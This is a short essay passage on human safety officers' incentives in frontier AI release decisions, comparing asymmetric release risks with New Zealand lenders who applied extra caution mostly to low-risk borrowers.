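Caution that seems excessive to a developer may be right for everyone else. A lender can harm a borrower by wrongly rejecting him, which may keep him from buying a house, or by wrongly accepting him, which may leave him with debts he can't pay. These harms are roughly similar in size, so it makes sense to worry about both. But with a frontier model, approving a dangerous release could do vastly more harm than delaying a safe one. A delay that cost $50 million would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points.

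This is a good reason to accept some excess caution from safety officers, but only if they are cautious about the right things. In New Zealand, the share of applications that led to loans fell most for people with credit scores above 700, and only slightly for those with scores below 500. MBIE warned that lenders may already have been turning away people with poor scores, and that a good score doesn't prove someone can afford a loan. Still, lenders seem to have applied much of the extra caution to low-risk borrowers.

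A safety chief could make the same mistake. She might spend a month having lawyers remove every definite statement from her report, which would protect her without making the model safer. And if she could be fined for approving an update without full tests but not for waiting, she would have a reason to delay even an update that fixed a serious flaw in a model already in use.
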